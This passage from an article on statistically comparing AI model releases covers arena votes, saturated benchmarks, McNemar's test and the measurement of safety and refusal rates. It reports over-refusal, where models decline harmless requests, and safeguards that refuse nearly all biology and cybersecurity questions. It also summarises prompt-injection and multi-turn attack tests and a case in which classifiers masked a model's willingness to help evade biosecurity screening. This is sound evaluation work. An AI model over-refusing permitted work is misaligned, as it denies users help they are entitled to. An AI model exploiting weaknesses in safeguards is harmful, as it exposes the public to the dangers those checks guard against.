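The 5-point reversal could be due to chance, but the 105-point lead is too large for that. The margins of error for the top 30 models in the first expert ranking were between 12 and 36 points, and even two margins of 36 would give a margin of only 51 on the difference. So the widening needs an explanation, and on average the two models must have been about even on the general prompts outside the Expert category. Their answers may have been equally good, or Opus 4.5 may have won some kinds of prompt and Grok 4.1 others. A table of wins, ties and losses by stratum could distinguish these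 cases, which the two ratings can't.

Different skills probably explain part of the widening. LMArena calculated each model's *expert advantage*, its expert rating minus its general rating. The median was +15 for models that think before answering and −9 for the others, which fits the idea that careful reasoning helps more on expert prompts. But Opus 4.5 had a larger advantage without thinking (+85) than with it (+52), so extra reasoning can't be the full explanation.

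Dilution is even less able to explain the results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Grok 4 had an expert rating of 1434, with a margin of 16 points, in the November ranking and an expert advantage of +22 in December. Together, these figures put Grok 4.1 roughly 50 points ahead of Grok 4 on general prompts and roughly 5 points ahead on expert ones. If saturated prompts had diluted an improvement, the lead should have grown on harder prompts. Instead it almost disappeared, so most of what Arena's voters liked about the new version seems not to have mattered on expert questions.

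Separating prompts by difficulty also changes who votes, because on Arena the person who asks the question judges the answers. A ranking on expert prompts is therefore largely a ranking by experts. LMArena attributes the clearer differences to experts' higher standards. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, found that professionals ask harder questions in their own fields. It classified 50.7% of legal professionals' questions about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about medicine as highly difficult.

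To separate the effect of difficulty from that of voters, experts could judge answers to general prompts, and ordinary users could judge answers to expert ones. If Opus 4.5 led only when experts voted, the difference would come from what experts value. If it led on expert prompts regardless of who voted, the difference would come from the prompts. The combined result may be good enough for a developer choosing a model for doctors or engineers, because those users will bring their own questions and standards.

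### New ways to use saturated tests

Two studies from 2026 look at the same problem in tests with fixed questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and score near the highest level that models have reached. If the top models can't be told apart but score well below that level, they call it stagnated. When two versions are compared, the same distinction separates a stratum where both do well from one where both fail. This is another reason to count "both are bad" votes separately, especially in the hardest stratum.

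Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with

S = e^(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by its standard error. S is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap becomes clearer. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate it as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. Their method treats the test as having about 22 questions, which gives an S of 0.82 and counts as high saturation. With all 500 questions, S is 0.01, which counts as low. Using the full number of questions hardly changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but it moved 82%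 of them to a different one of the five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the total of 29.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and benchmarks with more questions less saturated, though the effect of size is partly built into the saturation formula. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, harder questions and separate results for subgroups of questions, which is a form of stratification.

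*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, reuses existing benchmark questions but changes how the answers are judged. The study used four saturated benchmarks, with existing answers from eight strong models that had similar scores on each. For each question, a language model compared the answers in a knockout tournament, using a checklist that became more detailed in later rounds.

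In one programming task, the code must check that its inputs are whole numbers. The only criterion in the first checklist was whether an answer handled details that the tests didn't cover. Later checklists included whether the answer checked all three inputs and whether it rejected a decimal such as 3.0. Programs that pass the same tests can differ on these points, so a prompt that is saturated for an automatic test can still be contested for a stricter judge.

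The tournament needed about 12 calls to a language model per question, compared with 28 for judging every pair, and produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00. But the full comparison also relied on a language model, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models' original scores had a correlation of −0.57 with the full comparison. The original scores were so close that their order may have been mostly luck, or the judge may have been favoring something other than correct answers.

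SEAL's results also suggest that wide separation between models is a poor reason to choose a method. On the programming test, asking a judge to rank all eight answers at once spread the scores almost ten times as far apart as the original test did. The tournament spread them only about twice as far but agreed much better with the full comparison (0.95 against 0.69). A developer who adopts a stricter judge should check that users care about the differences it finds.

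### When the diluted win rate is the right one

Someone choosing a default model for millions of people can use the win rate on everyday prompts as it is, because a small lead accurately reflects how few answers the new version improves. In the opening example, quoting the 70% from the hard stratum to the arena's users would mislead them, because only one in ten of their prompts is in that stratum. If the new version costs twice as much, keeping the old one may be reasonable.

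Saturation can also be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a test is valid, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. A hospital that needs a model to format appointment letters should be glad if two versions tie with nearly perfect scores, and it would learn nothing useful by testing them on harder letters.

This argument depends on knowing what typical users ask, and an arena's prompts are only a rough guide to that. Zheng and colleagues believed that most of their site's users were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. Many newcomers just typed "hello". When Li, Chiang and Dunlap introduced the Hard Prompts category, Arena also limited each of its roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 occurrences, which removed 8.6% of all votes. This cap also reweights the prompts, which makes sense if the greetings came from people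 testing the site but would be wrong if they reflected how people normally use a chatbot. The best source for a developer's weights is a sample of its own users' requests.

Looking only at difficult cases has another drawback, which Arena discovered in its scores for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. One score, Steerability, had measured whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Arena explained on September 30, 2026, that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but the score did not reflect this. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge.

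On October 12, Arena made a similar change to Bash Recovery, which had measured how many turns a model took to recover from a command-line error and had ignored sessions without errors. The replacement, Bash Reliability, measures failures per command, so an error-free session improves the score. Many models' scores shifted, but Arena also replaced its method of detecting failures on the same day, so the new formula isn't the only possible cause.

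Such a score can mislead. Suppose two versions each do 1,000 tasks, and the new version has learned to avoid the easily fixed mistakes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 20 |
| Fixed after a correction | 80 | 12 |
| Share of mistakes fixed | 80% | 60% |
| Mistakes never fixed | 20 | 8 |

The new version looks worse at correcting itself, although it leaves fewer than half as many mistakes uncorrected. The two percentages cover different tasks, because each counts only the tasks where that version made a mistake. A developer can avoid this by choosing the difficult tasks in advance, giving the same ones to both versions and counting every attempt, including those without mistakes.

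## What does this mean for comparing safety and refusals across releases?

Recent models respond safely to almost every plainly harmful request, so nearly all the prompts in an ordinary safety test are saturated. Suppose a developer sends the same 10,000 harmful requests to two versions of a model, and a grader marks each response as safe or unsafe.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
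|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 9,900 | 20 | 9,920 |
| Old version unsafe | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 9,970 | 30 | 10,000 |

The failure rate fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. If a safe response beats an unsafe one and everything else is a tie, the new version has 70 wins, 20 losses and 9,910 ties. Its half-tie win rate is

(70 + 4,955) / 10,000 = 50.25%.

That is a lead of less than 2 Elo points, for a release that gives over 60% fewer unsafe responses. In a pass/fail test, the win rate depends only on the gap between the two failure rates:

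half-tie win rate = 1/2 + (old failure rate − new failure rate) / 2.

The old version failed on 0.8% of requests, so even a perfect successor would have a win rate of only 50.4%. The decisive win rate is 70 / 90, or 78%, but it leaves out the ties. Reporting both versions' failure rates shows how rare failures are and how much rarer they have become.

### McNemar's test

A *discordant prompt* is one that one version passes and the other fails. The example has 90 of them, and *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the sign test applied to those 90:

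z = (70 − 20) / √90 = 5.3.

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the failure rate runs from 0.31 to 0.69 percentage points.

An analyst who knew only the totals, 80 failures and 30, would have to treat them as results from two separate sets of requests, which gives a z-score of 4.8. More importantly, the totals don't show how many prompts only the new version failed. If its 30 failures had all been among the old version's 80, the failure rates would be the same, but the discordant prompts would have split 50–0 and the new version would have introduced no new failures. A developer should therefore publish all four counts in the table.

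The number of prompts also matters when failures are this rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older o3 model resisted 99.2% of attempts to trick it into producing violent content, and gpt-5-thinking resisted 99.9%. It describes the two models as generally on par across this and three similar categories. With 1,000 prompts, these scores would mean 8 failures against 1, with a p-value of at most 0.04. With 10,000 prompts, they would mean 80 failures against 10, and it would be unreasonable to call the models equal.

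### Reading the new failures

The z-score treats all failures alike, so someone still has to read the 20 responses that only the new version got wrong. If the old version's 70 failures were mostly crude jokes, and one of the new failures is a workable plan for poisoning a water supply, having 50 fewer failures would not justify releasing the new version.

Reading the outputs can also make a regression look less serious. The fast model in the GPT-5 release, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the rules but were low in severity.

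Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains a lower score in more detail. Most of the model's extra failures compared with Opus 5, another recent model, concerned illegal drugs. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. A charity that works with drug users might consider some of these responses good advice, so the failure rate depends on the grading policy as well as on the model.

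Some failures will be the grader's mistakes. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, it will add about ten false failures to each version's count, which could be a third of the new version's 30. These errors affect both versions about equally, so they also move the split of discordant prompts towards 50–50.

Other failures will be due to chance in sampling, so the developer should rerun both versions several times on all 90 discordant prompts and count only the new runs.

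### What can zero failures rule out?

A version that gives no unsafe responses to *n* requests may still have a failure rate, *f*, above zero. The chance of *n* safe responses in a row is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. Zero failures in *n* requests therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the *rule of three*. That limit is about 0.3% for 1,000 requests and 0.03% for 10,000. At 0.03%, a model would still give 300 unsafe responses per million harmful requests.

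OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break the company's harassment policy. A developer would need about 35,000 turns without a violation to rule out a rate that high.

Two perfect scores don't show that two versions are equally safe. If both versions pass all 1,000 requests, there are no discordant prompts, so McNemar's test can't detect a difference between them. One version could still fail an average of two in every thousand requests while the other never fails.

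The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive later, which is a poor assumption about attackers. Anthropic reports that a testing company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 without obtaining anything that could be turned into a cyberweapon. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.045%. But an attacker can use what they learn from each attempt to choose the next, and can keep trying. Even with a failure rate of 0.03% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

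OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers persist over several turns, reading the model's replies and changing their approach. Given *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them. A test like this saturates more slowly, because two versions that both resist almost all individual attempts may differ clearly over a hundred attempts.

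### Why preference votes suit refusals badly

All of this assumes that a grader has checked each response for safety. Preference votes only record which response the voter liked better, and on a public arena the person who makes a harmful request also judges the responses to it. Someone who wants help writing a threatening letter may well vote for the version that wrote it.

If every voter in the 10,000-request example behaved like this, the new version would lose the 70 prompts where only the old one complied and win the 20 where only the new one did. Its half-tie win rate would be 49.75% and its decisive win rate 22%. The safer version would look worse, although neither version's responses had changed. On the 10 requests where both failed, voters would tend to prefer the more useful answer, which is probably also the more dangerous one.

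Most of the remaining 9,900 votes would provide little information about safety. If both versions refuse, a voter can only record a tie or choose based on tone or wording. Even on everyday prompts, the annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called almost every pair a tie on safety.

An automatic judge's instructions can bias its verdicts much as a personal interest in the answer would. It may mark down a correct refusal if told to pick the more helpful answer, or reward refusing a harmless request if told to pick the safer one.

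The scoring method also changes how much refusals affect a version's result. Suppose two versions answer 100 harmless questions equally well, except that the new one refuses six. If a judge gives every answer 9 out of 10 and every refusal 0, the new version's average falls from 9 to 8.46, which could drop it several places on a leaderboard where scores are close. In a head-to-head test, it has 94 ties and 6 losses, which is a 47% win rate if each tie counts as half a win.

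A single preference score also combines unsafe compliance and *over-refusal* (declining a harmless request), which are opposite mistakes. In tests of cyber-related requests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often. If a new version corrects 40 unsafe responses and adds 40 unnecessary refusals, the wins and losses cancel and the win rate is 50%.

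Whether that release is an improvement depends partly on how often users make each kind of request. On Anthropic's Claude.ai website, Fable 5.1 gave an unsafe response to 0.47% of harmful test requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. At those rates, if people sent 10,000 harmful requests and a million such harmless ones, the model would give 47 unsafe responses and 3,400 unnecessary refusals. The two rates are similar, but a developer would want to know both counts before changing how cautious the model is.

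Preference votes are useful once a grader has established that both responses are safe. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training its models to give *safe completions*, which help as far as the safety policy allows instead of refusing. A safe completion and a refusal would both pass a safety test, but most people would find the safe completion more useful. Votes can also detect needless lecturing, which a count of refusals would miss. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or to add judgmental caveats.

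### Testing the model without its outer safeguards

A chatbot's safety depends on the model's own training and on separate programs, called *classifiers*, that block dangerous exchanges. If the classifiers block every dangerous exchange, a test of the finished product can't show whether the model itself has become less safe.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. The variants had the same underlying model but different safeguards. When asked for help evading biosecurity screening, every variant with full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused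 every request.

If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored perfectly on this task both before and after the correction. The weakness would still have mattered if an attacker had later found a way around the classifiers. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their standard safety tests without these outer safeguards, which keeps such differences visible. The results then describe the model alone and may look much worse than what users encounter.

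A few paragraphs of instructions can change how releases compare on safety and refusals. Anthropic tests each model twice, once through its API (the interface for programmers) with no standing instructions, and once on Claude.ai, where the model receives a *system prompt* containing instructions on how to behave. The tests use harmful and harmless requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages.

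| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

On the API, unsafe responses rose from 3.06% with Fable 5 to 5.33% with Fable 5.1. The rate rose by about three quarters, but this gives Fable 5.1 a half-tie win rate of 48.9%, a deficit of only 8 Elo points. The increase is about three times the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Claude.ai, the two versions were level.

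Whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 ranks as safer also depends on the system prompt. Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe responses than Opus 5 without a system prompt (5.33% against 3.66%) but fewer with one (0.47% against 1.46%). Anthropic's summary says that Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models, which is right for a programmer who adds no system prompt but not for someone who uses the website.

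### From saturated tests to harder ones

In August 2025, OpenAI called its standard test of disallowed content "relatively saturated". Its recent models had nearly perfect scores, and small changes in score no longer showed whether a release was safer. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results and switch to *Production Benchmarks*, a set of longer, multilingual conversations that represent real use.

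On the standard test, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly below o3 on requests for personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. On the harder test, gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on violent and nonviolent illicit requests, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Three smaller regressions weren't statistically significant.

In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI published Production Benchmark scores for several releases. These are the scores for two kinds of illicit behaviour:

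| Release | Violent | Nonviolent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 95.7% | 99.0% |

Failures on nonviolent requests fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this part of the harder test is now close to saturated as well. Between the June release and GPT-5.6 Sol, nonviolent failures fell by about three quarters while violent ones rose from 3.3% to 4.1%. The average of the two scores rose only from 97.7% to 97.8%.

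The same thing happened faster in tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. The table shows how often each model resisted the attacks in two such tests that OpenAI used.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
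| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 32 points apart on the first test, but that test can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Terra, a cheaper related model. Terra does better than Sol on the second test. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them.

The replacement uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks. Resistance to its indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If both models faced the same attacks, the half-tie win rate would be only 51.8%, even though the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On attacks where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.99%, so OpenAI already considers that test saturated too.

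A harder test doesn't always separate versions better. HealthBench tests how safely and how well models answer health questions, and its scores here include a correction for length.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

HealthBench Hard leaves plenty of room for improvement, but its scores show no more progress than those of the original HealthBench. Scores on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, rose by 14 points. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling. It recommends HealthBench Professional because gains on that test have been much more predictive of gains on its other internal tests, which is a better reason than choosing whichever test shows the most progress.

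Anthropic's counterpart to these harder tests is a set of conversations in which a simulated user gradually works towards a harmful goal. On single requests about child safety, all five Claude models in the Fable 5.1 card gave a harmless response at least 99.9% of the time through the API. In longer conversations, they behaved appropriately from start to finish 84% to 89% of the time.

The test had room to show a difference between the models, but it was too small to establish the one it found. Fable 5.1 scored 84%, with a margin of error of 6 points, and Fable 5 scored 88%, with a margin of 5. The 4-point gap is well within the combined margin of almost 8. A newer Anthropic test of online influence campaigns produces ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Conversations from the same scenario are similar, so these 160 give less information than 160 unrelated ones would.

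Separate results for each subject can show what an overall score hides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 found that the model was similar overall to earlier Claude models and rarely over-refused, but had regressed on suicide and self-harm. If 16 subjects have equal weight, a five-point fall in one lowers the overall score by only about 0.3 points.

### Do harder tests allow comparisons with older releases?

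Safety and refusal scores from the same table can usually be compared across releases, provided the developer ran every version on the same prompts and used the same grader, but scores from different system cards usually can't. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers shouldn't directly compare new scores with those in older cards. Anthropic notes that its figures for earlier models differ from those it first published because of routine updates to the tests.

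Suppose the old version scored 98% last year but would score only 95% with the stricter grader the developer has since adopted. If the new version scores 96% with the stricter grader, it is one point better than the old version, even though its score is two points lower than last year's.

OpenAI deals with this by retesting earlier models, although it uses their latest versions rather than the ones it originally released. A developer who wants to compare releases over several years should keep the original versions available, or at least save their responses so a new grader can score them. Saved responses won't help with a new set of prompts, or with conversations in which the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

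A shared table can still favour the newer version because of how the developer chose the prompts. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.2 report that it built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly. Some of the new version's improvement on such a test will come from that selection.

The fixed attack prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card show this problem more clearly. Attacking models wrote them specifically to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in GPT-6 Astra's training. This checks whether the new model learned to resist only familiar attackers, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A fairer test would also include prompts written with equal effort to defeat GPT-6 Astra.

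Random samples of real conversations avoid both kinds of selection. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow this use of their data, and had both models rewrite the last reply. An automatic grader then counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules.

Only two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The rise in sexual content is a 40% increase in violations, but it would produce a half-tie win rate of 49.99% in a head-to-head comparison.

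OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of replies as independent. If both models rewrote the same conversations, McNemar's test could use the pairing, though with so few failures the gain might be small. OpenAI also accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of violation and didn't correct for testing several. With ten kinds and no real changes, it should expect one false alarm on average, so the two findings justify a closer look but aren't firm proof.

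Realistic samples need to be large because failures are rare in them. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.07% with 80% probability takes about 235,000 replies from each version at the usual 5% significance threshold. The grader also has to be accurate, and OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare violations. Testers can find a weakness with far fewer prompts by using a hard test, but they need a sample of ordinary use to estimate how often users will run into it.

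### When another model answers the request

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards for organizations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms the same arrangement for the November release.

When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, respond to requests on some topics rather than simply refusing them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said this *fallback* happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests.

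On those requests, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 means comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. The two answers will usually differ in wording, so a judge may still pick a winner, but neither side has an advantage. Fallbacks therefore dilute Fable 5's lead just as saturated prompts do.

If Fable 5 wins 75% of the time on the other requests, a fallback rate of 5% lowers its overall win rate to about 74%, a rate of 35% to 66%, and a rate of 100% to 50%. On a safety test made up entirely of flagged biology questions, the two models would appear equally safe, regardless of how Fable 5 would have answered without the fallback.

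Outside evaluators had to decide who should get credit for the fallback answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes several approaches. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

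Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals by Fable 5 on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the responses could have missed it. The paper separately compared Fable 5 with other models on "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 had completed without help from Opus 4.8.

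These choices can change a ranking. Suppose Fable 5 attempts 1,000 tasks, handles 650 alone and completes 390 of those 650. The other 350 go to Opus 4.8, which completes 140.

| How to score the fallbacks | Calculation | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Include Opus 4.8's answers | (390 + 140) / 1,000 | 53% |
| Count every fallback as a failure | 390 / 1,000 | 39% |
| Leave the fallbacks out | 390 / 650 | 60% |

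A rival that completes half of the 1,000 tasks would rank below Fable 5 under the first rule and above it under the second. Under the third, the rival's 50% can't be compared with Fable 5's score until the evaluator recalculates it on the same 650 tasks. The first rule suits a customer who will accept an answer from either model. The third is better for studying the model itself, but it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would have done on the subjects it wasn't allowed to answer.

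Fallbacks can also make the same model look better or worse over time. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced on August 7 that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Suppose 20% of a biologist's requests used to go to Opus 4.8, and only 3% do now. If Fable 5 beats a rival 70% of the time and Opus 4.8 beats it half the time, the change to the safeguards alone raises the biologist's win rate against that rival from 66% to 69.4%, a gain of 27 Elo points.

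The opposite mistake is to blame the model for the effects of its safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts how users insisted in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Since the hardest tasks are often the contested ones, even a low fallback rate can remove much of the difference the comparison should measure.

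Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. The gap, according to paddo, came from cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks with no cybersecurity content. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would therefore come closer to isolating changes in the model, while comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 shows what most customers would notice.

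According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. These attacks count as failures of the product because the attacker got harmful help from it, but retraining Fable 5.1 wouldn't fix them. Evaluators should therefore record which model wrote each response.
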